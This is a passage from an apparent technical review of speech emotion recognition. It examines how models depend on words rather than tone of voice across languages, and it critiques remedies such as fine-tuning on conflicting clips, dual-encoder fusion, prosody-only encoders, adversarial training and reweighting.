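| Chinese encoder, trained on Chinese emotion labels | 91.4% | 62.8% |
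| German encoder, trained on German emotion labels | 52.2% | 98.9% |
| Chinese encoder, trained on German emotion labels | – | 98.5% |
| German encoder, trained on Chinese emotion labels | 84.2% | – |

Both groups of listeners did far better than chance in a language they couldn't understand, in line with older listening studies that Geng and colleagues review. The German listeners did slightly better on Chinese than the Chinese listeners. Each group had six people, so the German listeners may just have been better at the task. They also scored ten points higher on English clips, a second language for both groups.

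Averaging over the two languages removes most of that difference. Native listeners did 18.4 points better than foreign ones on German and 3.1 points worse on Chinese, so knowing the language gave an average advantage of about 8 points. For the models, the advantage was 36.1 points on German and 39.2 on Chinese, or about 38 on average. Adapters, which are small trainable additions to the encoders, raised the best scores in the unfamiliar language to 70.7% on German and 58.5% on Chinese. The score on German is within three points of the Chinese listeners' score, too small a gap to show which did better with so few listeners, while the score on Chinese is still 24 points below the German listeners' score.

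Geng and colleagues suggest that the models lose accuracy because their encoders turn sound into linguistic information, such as word identity and meaning, which differs between languages. This may be part of the reason, but it is different from the lexical shortcut, in which a classifier predicts emotion from the words. The classifier trained on ESD lost almost 29 points on German, even though ESD has the same sentences in every emotion and so gave it no reason to learn that shortcut.

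Differences in how the voice conveyed emotion may also explain this. Average pitch was highest for happy speech in the Chinese recordings and for angry speech in the German ones. Speaking rate varied significantly with emotion only in Chinese. A model that learned from the German actor to associate very high pitch with anger would tend to mislabel happy Chinese speakers as angry. The German-trained model did confuse anger and happiness more often than people did.

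### A new language usually means a new dataset

In this experiment, the speakers, recording equipment and acting style changed along with the language. One man recorded all the German clips, so the German-trained classifier was tested in German on the same voice it was trained on. The Chinese clips came from ten other speakers. The listeners had not trained on any of these recordings, so they did not have this advantage on the German clips.

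The last two rows of the table don't show which change mattered. The Chinese encoder reached 98.5% on German after its classifier was trained on German emotion labels, so pretraining in a different language was hardly an obstacle. But those labels came with 1,600 examples of the actor's voice, so the classifier could have learned either how emotion sounds in German or how this actor expresses it.

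A change of speakers alone can make a large difference to a model's accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) argue that scores above 90% on emotion benchmarks may partly reflect learning who is speaking. Their audit trains each model twice with the same architecture, features and training method, once with the usual random split of clips and once with the test speakers held out. They applied it to seven model configurations from five papers. Without such a check, part of the drop in accuracy on a new language may be due to unfamiliar speakers.

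Scores also depend on the dataset. Peng and colleagues' HuBERT and Whisper classifiers scored 24 to 26 points higher on the German EmoDB than on the Italian EMOVO, although both datasets were new to the classifiers and both consist of actors speaking fixed sentences. Much of the gap probably comes from the actors, the recordings or the clarity of the acting, rather than from Italian being harder than German.

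Choosing similar datasets helps a little in isolating the effect of language. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) tested whether models treat women and men equally in a new language after being transferred between MSP-Podcast and BIIC-Podcast, a collection of Taiwanese Mandarin podcasts. Both datasets contain natural speech, which removes the difference between acted and spontaneous emotion, but the speakers, topics and annotators still change with the language.

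Accent studies also have trouble separating accent from other differences between recordings. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) kept the speaker the same by analysing messages dictated by one reader who deliberately mixed accents. The 25 messages that sounded mostly South Asian had about the same error rate as the others, but 16 of them were recorded with a fan running, so the test couldn't separate the effect of accent from that of noise.

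### A design that could separate the causes

To isolate the effect of language, researchers could record people who have spoken two languages, such as English and German, since childhood.

1. Twenty bilingual speakers record in both languages on the same day, with the same microphone.
2. They say matched sentences, such as "I got the job" and its German translation, with pleasant, unpleasant and neutral wording. They say every sentence in every tone, as in EMIS.
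3. Listeners who know only one of the languages name the tone. If they recognise it equally well in the two sets of recordings, the speakers expressed emotion equally clearly in both.
4. A text-only classifier for each language predicts the emotion from the transcripts. If it finds the German wording less emotional than the English, the translations need more work.
5. The emotion model, trained on English from other speakers, then classifies all the clips.

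The table shows two models' hypothetical accuracies at recognizing tone. One model relies partly on English words, and the other uses only the voice but has learned cues that work less well in German.

| Model and language | Words match tone | Neutral words | Words conflict with tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses words, English | 85% | 60% | 35% |
| Uses words, German | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Uses only the voice, English | 60% | 60% | 60% |
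| Uses only the voice, German | 45% | 45% | 45% |

If the three kinds of clips are equally common, the first model's overall accuracy is 60% in both languages, so a single score would hide the shortcut. On ordinary recordings, in which the words usually match the tone, it would appear to lose up to 25 points in German. The second model loses 15 points whatever the words are. A real model could have both kinds of loss, and the neutral clips would show how much of the total has nothing to do with the words.

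A similar design would work for accents, with speakers who can switch naturally between two accents of English. *Analyzing the Impact of Accent on English Speech* (2025) describes a source of suitable matched sentences, L2-ARCTIC, in which 24 people with six native languages read the same prompts as native speakers in an earlier collection. Those are plain readings, so researchers would have to record emotional versions. They could then check whether emotion errors occur mainly on clips where a speech recogniser also gets the emotional word wrong. Mumbling can obscure both the word and the tone, so they would need the neutral sentences here too.

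Even bilingual speakers may express anger differently in each language. If their anger is quieter in German, both the voice and the words change, and the model's accuracy on the neutral sentences will drop because of a cultural difference rather than the recording.

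## Can training make models use the voice?

Telling an audio language model to ignore the words did not make it rely on the voice, but training can change the model itself. Training a model to rely less on the words may lower its accuracy on ordinary speech, where the words usually suggest the right emotion. Pepino and colleagues found that adding text to audio raised average recall on podcasts by about 13 points. Their audio system was simple, so a better one would probably lose less by ignoring the words.

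### Training on clips whose words don't reveal the tone

The most direct remedy is to train on data where the words don't help identify the emotion. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three audio language models on the 65,534 training clips of CREMA-ASIS, their dataset of Reddit comments turned into synthesised speech with acted tones. A model that used only the sentiment of the words could get 26.8% of the training clips right, by answering "sad" for neutral words and "angry" for the rest. Answering "angry" every time would get 26.4% right, so using the sentiment adds less than half a percentage point.

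The models again had to judge the voice and the words in the same answer. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned them with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. They also included clips from CREMA-D and MELD so that the models could still recognize emotions missing from the synthetic data. MELD's labels describe the utterance as a whole, so training on its clips still rewarded the models for using the words.

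The table shows how often the models identified the emotion of the voice before and after fine-tuning. The LISTEN columns cover 1,123 questions about the voice, none of which use clips from CREMA-D or MELD.

| Model | CREMA-ASIS, before | CREMA-ASIS, after | LISTEN, before | LISTEN, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 35.6% | 78.3% | 51.5% | 57.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | 42.1% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 48.1% |
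| Audio Flamingo 3 | 42.6% | 75.1% | 60.7% | 62.0% |

After training, the share of CREMA-ASIS clips for which a model judged both the voice and the words correctly rose from between 21% and 32% to about 68%. The models didn't achieve this by memorising sentences or speakers, because the test clips had new sentences and new actors.

However, all three models now did better than the human listeners, who had recognised the intended tone in about 65% of a sample of the clips, so the models may have learned cues that have little to do with audible emotion. One synthesiser produced every clip, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may have left artefacts people can't hear. Their filter could be another source of cues. It kept clips that its classifier labelled "happy" or "sad" only if the label matched the intended tone, so whatever features of the sound led the classifier to those labels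 also revealed the correct answer.

Much less of the improvement carried over to LISTEN. Qwen2-Audio gained 42.7 points on CREMA-ASIS but only 5.5 on LISTEN. With 1,123 questions, the margin of error for a difference between two independent scores is about four points, so the changes for the other two models could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues suggest instead that Kimi-Audio's score fell because the new training may have weakened what it had learned from recordings in the test. Its developers had already trained it on RAVDESS, IEMOCAP and a third emotion dataset, SAVEE, all of which are part of LISTEN. If so, its original 51.6% was partly due to familiarity with those recordings, and fine-tuning removed that advantage without making the model worse at recognising tone in general. Scores for each source dataset would show whether this is right, but the paper doesn't include them.

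The weak transfer fits the results of Ge and colleagues, whose classifier trained on synthesised speech was close to chance on human recordings from TESS. But LISTEN is also a poor test of this remedy, because few of its clips have words that conflict with the tone. When the two agree, switching from the words to the voice doesn't improve a model's score. EMIS would be a better test, because it has clips with conflicting words and speech from other synthesisers, but Chen and colleagues didn't use it.

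### What fine-tuning changed inside the models

In Qwen2-Audio, fine-tuning raised a linear probe's accuracy on tone from 58.7% to 75.4% in the last layer, but only from 75.4% to 77.9% in the speech encoder. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the language model learning to keep the information about tone and use it in its answers.

Kimi-Audio's judgements of the words also changed after fine-tuning. On LISTEN's questions about the words, its agreement with the benchmark's labels fell from 56.5% to 33.0%. Those labels mostly reflect the voice, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Kimi-Audio got worse at judging the words. Its agreement with Qwen3-32B, which judged the transcripts alone, rose from 59.4% to 73.1%. The voice may have influenced Kimi-Audio's judgements of the words less after fine-tuning than before.

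To measure any loss of accuracy on ordinary speech, Chen and colleagues asked the models for the emotion or sentiment of MELD clips, without mentioning words or voice.

| Model | Emotion, before | Emotion, after | Sentiment, before | Sentiment, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.8% | 52.9% | 54.5% | 58.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 34.2% | 53.6% | 47.6% | 54.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 51.7% | 53.2% | 62.9% | 60.3% |

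The only loss was in Audio Flamingo 3's sentiment accuracy, which fell by 2.6 points. Word error rate stayed at about 7%. But the fine-tuning data included MELD's own training clips, which probably raised these scores. We don't know how training on CREMA-ASIS alone would affect them. In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, CREMA-D restored a contrastive model's ability to recognise emotion, but keyword accuracy fell by about six points.

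Another missing comparison is a model fine-tuned on the same number of synthesised clips with words that match the tone. Its improvement on CREMA-ASIS would show whether the original gain came from training on this synthesiser's speech, if the two models improved equally, or from the conflicting words, if the new model improved much less.

### Separate pathways for voice and words

A second remedy changes the architecture. Huang and colleagues published a fusion method called FAS together with their benchmark of conflicting clips, and Peng and colleagues later presented it as DAS. The method combines two frozen encoders. Whisper's encoder is meant to supply the words. The other encoder comes from MingTok-Audio, an audio tokeniser that compresses speech into short vectors from which a decoder can rebuild the sound.

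1. Whisper turns the clip into a sequence of vectors with 1,280 numbers each, and MingTok-Audio turns it into a sequence of vectors with 64 numbers each.
2. Averaging every five neighbouring vectors shortens both sequences. Each average represents a short segment of the clip.
3. Each segment's vector f gets an "energy" score, which is its length: s = ‖f‖ = √(f₁² + f₂² + …). DAS keeps the 16 highest-scoring segments from Whisper and the eight highest-scoring ones from MingTok-Audio.
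4. Two learned matrices convert the selected vectors to a common size of 512 numbers. Together they form a list C of 24 vectors.
5. Two learned vectors, the queries Q, extract information from the list. For each query, the network calculates how relevant each of the 24 vectors is and takes a weighted average. Two further steps refine the result:

A = Attention(Q, W_k C, W_v C)

Z = LayerNorm(Q + A)

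X = LayerNorm(Z + MLP(Z))

W_k and W_v are learned matrices, LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard range, and MLP is a small neural network. A classifier predicts one of seven emotions from the average of the two vectors in X.

The "energy" in step 3 is the length of a segment's vector, not its loudness. A segment with the vector (3, 4) scores 5, and one with (1, 0) scores 1. Huang and colleagues chose this measure because emotional moments often produce stronger activation in a network, but the segments with the longest vectors aren't necessarily the most emotional.

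No part of the method's training separates voice from words, although both papers describe it as disentangling them. The only objective is to predict the right emotion. Whisper's high score on ESD showed that its vectors contain a good deal of information about tone, and MingTok-Audio's vectors must contain the words, or the decoder couldn't rebuild intelligible speech. Each of DAS's two sources of features therefore probably contains both kinds of information.

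### Better listening or more features?

DAS classified 59.4% of the TWIN-SER clips correctly, compared with 47.3% for a simple classifier that used only Whisper. With 378 clips, the DAS score has a standard error of √(.594 × .406 / 378), or 2.5 points, and a 95% margin of error of about five points. The Whisper score has nearly the same margin. The 12.1-point difference has a margin of about seven, so the true advantage is probably between five and 19 points.

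This calculation accounts only for the uncertainty from the choice of clips. The team trained with a single random seed, and another seed could have given a different score. The DAS score corresponds to a whole number of clips out of 384, but Whisper's corresponds to a whole number out of 383, so the team may not have tested the two systems on exactly the same set.

To find out which parts of DAS matter, Peng and colleagues replaced them one at a time.

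| System | TWIN-SER | MELD | RAVDESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper alone | 47.3% | 49.6% | 62.3% |
| Both encoders, vectors joined end to end | 53.7% | 52.9% | 75.4% |
| Both encoders, with a learned weight for each | 53.1% | 52.7% | 73.8% |
| DAS with randomly chosen segments | 55.5% | 52.7% | 73.8% |
| DAS without learned queries | 56.0% | 48.7% | 67.3% |
| Full DAS | 59.4% | 51.9% | 76.6% |

Joining the two sets of vectors end to end, without queries, gives 6.4 of the 12.1 points. The remaining 5.7-point difference is within its margin of error.

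These results may also be too high because Peng and colleagues chose the number of segments based on accuracy on TWIN-SER itself. The six combinations they tried scored between 55.2% and 59.4%, averaging 57.1%, and they reported the best one. Choosing the number on a separate set of conflicting clips would have avoided this problem.

With 16 Whisper segments, accuracy fell from 59.4% with eight tokeniser segments to 56.8% with 16 and 55.2% with 32. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they don't support the idea that the tokeniser supplies the tone Whisper lacks, because adding segments should then have helped, or at least done no harm. Peng and colleagues suggest that the additional segments contain misleading prosody that interferes with the words, which is a strange explanation for a benchmark where the tone of voice always conveys the correct emotion and the words are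 misleading.

The team also replaced Whisper with CLAP, an encoder trained to match sounds with written descriptions. CLAP alone scored 34.5% on TWIN-SER, and 33.9% with MingTok-Audio added. On RAVDESS, the same addition raised CLAP's score from 47.4% to 62.5%, so the tokeniser does help there.

The large gain on TWIN-SER therefore seems to require Whisper, and some of it may come from how DAS uses Whisper's vectors. The Whisper classifier averaged all the vectors in a clip, while DAS selects segments and weights them. Neither paper ran Whisper's vectors through DAS without the tokeniser, which would show how much this difference matters.

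A model can score higher on TWIN-SER without recognizing tone any better. Suppose the Whisper classifier used the voice for 47.3% of clips and followed the misleading words for the rest. If it instead guessed among the seven emotions on those remaining clips, its accuracy would rise to .473 + .527 / 7 = 54.8%. This change could account for more than half of the gain. Telling it apart from better recognition of tone would require scores against the word labels, which are missing.

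DAS appears to lose little performance on ordinary speech. It did slightly better than Whisper alone on MELD and about as well on two unfamiliar datasets, Emo-Emilia (51.1% against 50.5%) and EmoDB (68.1% against 68.8%). On the Italian dataset EMOVO, it scored 40.0% against 43.1%, a difference that could be chance.

Of the four unfamiliar datasets, only TWIN-SER shows a clear gain. DAS may be better at handling conflict between words and tone, or the gain may reflect the choice of settings on TWIN-SER. A tokeniser designed for generating speech may also work particularly well on synthesised clips.

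### Using only pitch, loudness and pauses

Developers can also train a model without giving it any words. In *Prosodic Structure Beyond Lexical Content*, Wallbridge, Minixhofer and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder, the Masked Prosody Model, on pitch, loudness and whether the voice is active. They took each measurement about every ten milliseconds, normalised it within the utterance and rounded it to one of 128 levels. They then hid about half of each sequence and trained the model to reconstruct the missing values, using more than 500 hours of audiobooks.

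The model can't identify "wonderful" or "dreadful" from these measurements, but it can pick up the rhythm of a sentence. A linear probe on its vectors predicted the number of syllables in an utterance with a correlation of .81. If a dataset repeats a few sentences, a classifier could still learn to recognise some of them by their rhythm.

Wallbridge and colleagues tested the encoder on RAVDESS, which has eight emotions. They used a linear probe and a larger probe that could learn patterns over time.

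| Input | Accuracy, linear probe | Accuracy, larger probe |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch, loudness and voice activity, unprocessed | 10% | 22% |
| Masked Prosody Model | 24% | 37% |
| wav2vec | 54% | 63% |
| HuBERT | 63% | 65% |

Pretraining made the three measurements much more useful, especially when the model had to fill long gaps. The linear probe's accuracy was 15% with gaps of about 40 milliseconds, 21% with gaps of about 1.3 seconds, and 24% with gaps of random length. Much of the emotional information seems to lie in how pitch and loudness change over a phrase.

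HuBERT still did far better. RAVDESS uses fixed sentences, so the words can't explain HuBERT's advantage there. Its vectors must contain information about other properties of the voice, probably including breathiness and roughness. Normalising each utterance also removed its overall pitch and loudness, which might have helped to identify anger. The Masked Prosody Model avoids the lexical shortcut but discards a large part of the tone of voice.

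Wallbridge and colleagues didn't test emotion recognition on ordinary conversation, so we don't know how much worse the model would do there. It would probably do much worse, since it is missing the words and much of the voice.

*VowelPrompt (2026)* gives a large language model written descriptions of the prosody of individual vowels, alongside the words, to help it judge emotion. The model keeps any benefit it gets from the words on ordinary speech, but it can also still follow them when they mislead. The paper reports fine-tuning on IEMOCAP and MELD, where words and tone usually agree, so good results there wouldn't show which of the two the model relies on.

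### Training one model on content and acoustics

In *Leveraging Content and Acoustic Representations for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Dutta and Ganapathy (2024) made an earlier attempt to represent words and voice separately. They trained their model, CARE, on 230 hours of MSP-Podcast without emotion labels. The recording passes through six shared Transformer layers before the network splits into two branches.

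The semantic branch learns to predict what a text model would make of the transcript. Whisper transcribes the clip, the language model RoBERTa converts the transcript into a single vector, and the branch has to produce the same vector from the audio. The acoustic branch has to predict low-level features of the sound, including pitch, 50 times per second. Both losses are mean squared errors, and training minimises their sum:

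L = L_semantic + λ L_acoustic, with λ = 1

Dutta and Ganapathy then froze the encoder and trained a small classifier for each dataset, using one branch or both. Every classifier also had access to the shared layers. The text system in the table used Whisper's transcripts and RoBERTa. All scores are weighted F1.

| Dataset | Text system | Semantic branch | Acoustic branch | Both branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
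| IEMOCAP, four emotions | 62.0% | 66.4% | 65.9% | 69.4% |
| MELD | 49.3% | 47.4% | 47.0% | 48.1% |
| CMU-MOSI (online opinion videos) | 75.1% | 64.2% | 64.2% | 66.7% |
| RAVDESS, sung sentences | 9.6% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| EmoDB | 15.0% | 75.4% | 78.6% | 83.4% |

The semantic branch and the shared layers scored 75.4% on EmoDB and 55.2% on the sung sentences. If they had supplied only words, they should have done as badly as the text system, so they must have supplied a lot of information about the voice. Much of that information could come from the shared layers, which are taken from WavLM. A semantic target encourages a branch to represent the words but doesn't make it discard the tone.

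Using both branches worked better than using the acoustic branch alone on every dataset, by 4.8 points on EmoDB, where the words are almost no help, and by 1.1 on MELD, where they are useful. At least some of the gain must therefore have come from having more features to choose from, and the same could be true of DAS.

CARE was at least as accurate as similar encoders on ordinary speech. On IEMOCAP it scored 69.4%, against 65.9% for WavLM. But it was 8.4 points worse than the text system on CMU-MOSI, where wording reveals much of the sentiment. Nothing in CARE's design makes a classifier favor the acoustic branch when the two branches disagree. If the words predict the labels in the training data, the classifier can learn the lexical shortcut from CARE's vectors, as it can from any other encoder's.

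### Removing the words by adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to make an encoder discard unwanted information. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict that information from the encoder's vectors, while the encoder learns to make the adversary fail. For the lexical shortcut, the adversary could try to predict the word label. The encoder would then minimise

L = L_emotion − λ L_words

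where L_words is the adversary's error and λ sets how much weight it gets. Developers usually implement this with a gradient reversal layer, which flips the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the encoder.

Recent studies apply the method to information other than words. *Learning Emotion-discriminative Representations for Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Speech Emotion Recognition (2026)* uses gradient reversal to stop a model from using the speaker's identity as a shortcut. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies (2026)*, a survey, describes similar methods for removing demographic information and mentions their use in emotion recognition to counter bias from the annotators' gender. Even if the method works for speakers or demographic groups, it may not work for words, which are much more numerous and change throughout a clip.

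*SISER (2026)* identifies two weaknesses of the usual approach. The first is that gradient reversal trains the encoder to make the adversary wrong, but doesn't specify how. If there are only two possible answers and the adversary is always wrong, the encoder's output still contains the information, because reversing the adversary's answers would recover it. *SISER* instead trains the encoder to make every answer look equally likely. The second weakness is that a small adversary may miss information that a larger one would find. Both weaknesses would matter when removing information about words. For example, an adversary that detected only words such as "happy" and "sad" would miss the emotion in "my dog died this morning".

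Ordinary emotion datasets create another problem for adversarial training. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of happy and sad clips, and the words match the tone in 80% of them. Even if the encoder represented the tone perfectly and discarded every word, the adversary could predict the word label with 80% accuracy by copying the tone. To reduce that to 50%, the encoder would have to remove information about the tone too, so the model would lose accuracy on the voice itself as well as the help that the words provide. This conflict disappears if the words match the tone in exactly half of the clips, but training on such data is itself a remedy for the shortcut.

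### Balancing sentences across emotions

CREMA-D's fixed sentences already provide this balance, and CREMA-ASIS comes close to it with synthesis. When training on existing recordings of conversation, developers could give more weight to the rarer combinations of words and tone.

In the earlier toy dataset of 80 conversation clips, each of the four matching combinations of words and tone has 11 clips, and each of the 12 conflicting ones has three. If each matching clip has a weight of 1 and each conflicting clip a weight of 11/3 (about 3.7), all 16 combinations have the same total weight and the words no longer predict the tone. But the 36 conflicting clips then carry three-quarters of the weight, which reduces the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², from 80 to about 59. Balancing the dataset by discarding the excess matching clips instead would leave only 48.

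The labels could be a bigger problem than the smaller sample. If happy words led annotators to label a sad voice "happy", the clip counts as a match when it is really a conflict. If a labeling mistake makes a real match look like a conflict, the weighting counts that clip almost four times. The method therefore needs labels from people who judged the tone without being influenced by the words, and conversation datasets don't have them.

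Balanced training can also make a model less accurate when the voice is ambiguous but the words help predict the emotion, and better labels can't fix this. Suppose the voice in a clip of good news could equally well be happy or sad. In the dataset above, good news comes with a happy voice in 11 clips and a sad one in three, so a model that uses the words would be right 11 times out of 14, or 79%. A model trained on balanced data has learned that the words don't predict the emotion, so it would be right half the time.

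A system with separate outputs could avoid part of this loss. The fine-tuned models of Chen and colleagues output both the emotion of the voice and the sentiment of the words. A user could combine the two outputs to judge how a caller feels, or use only the voice output if they already have the transcript.
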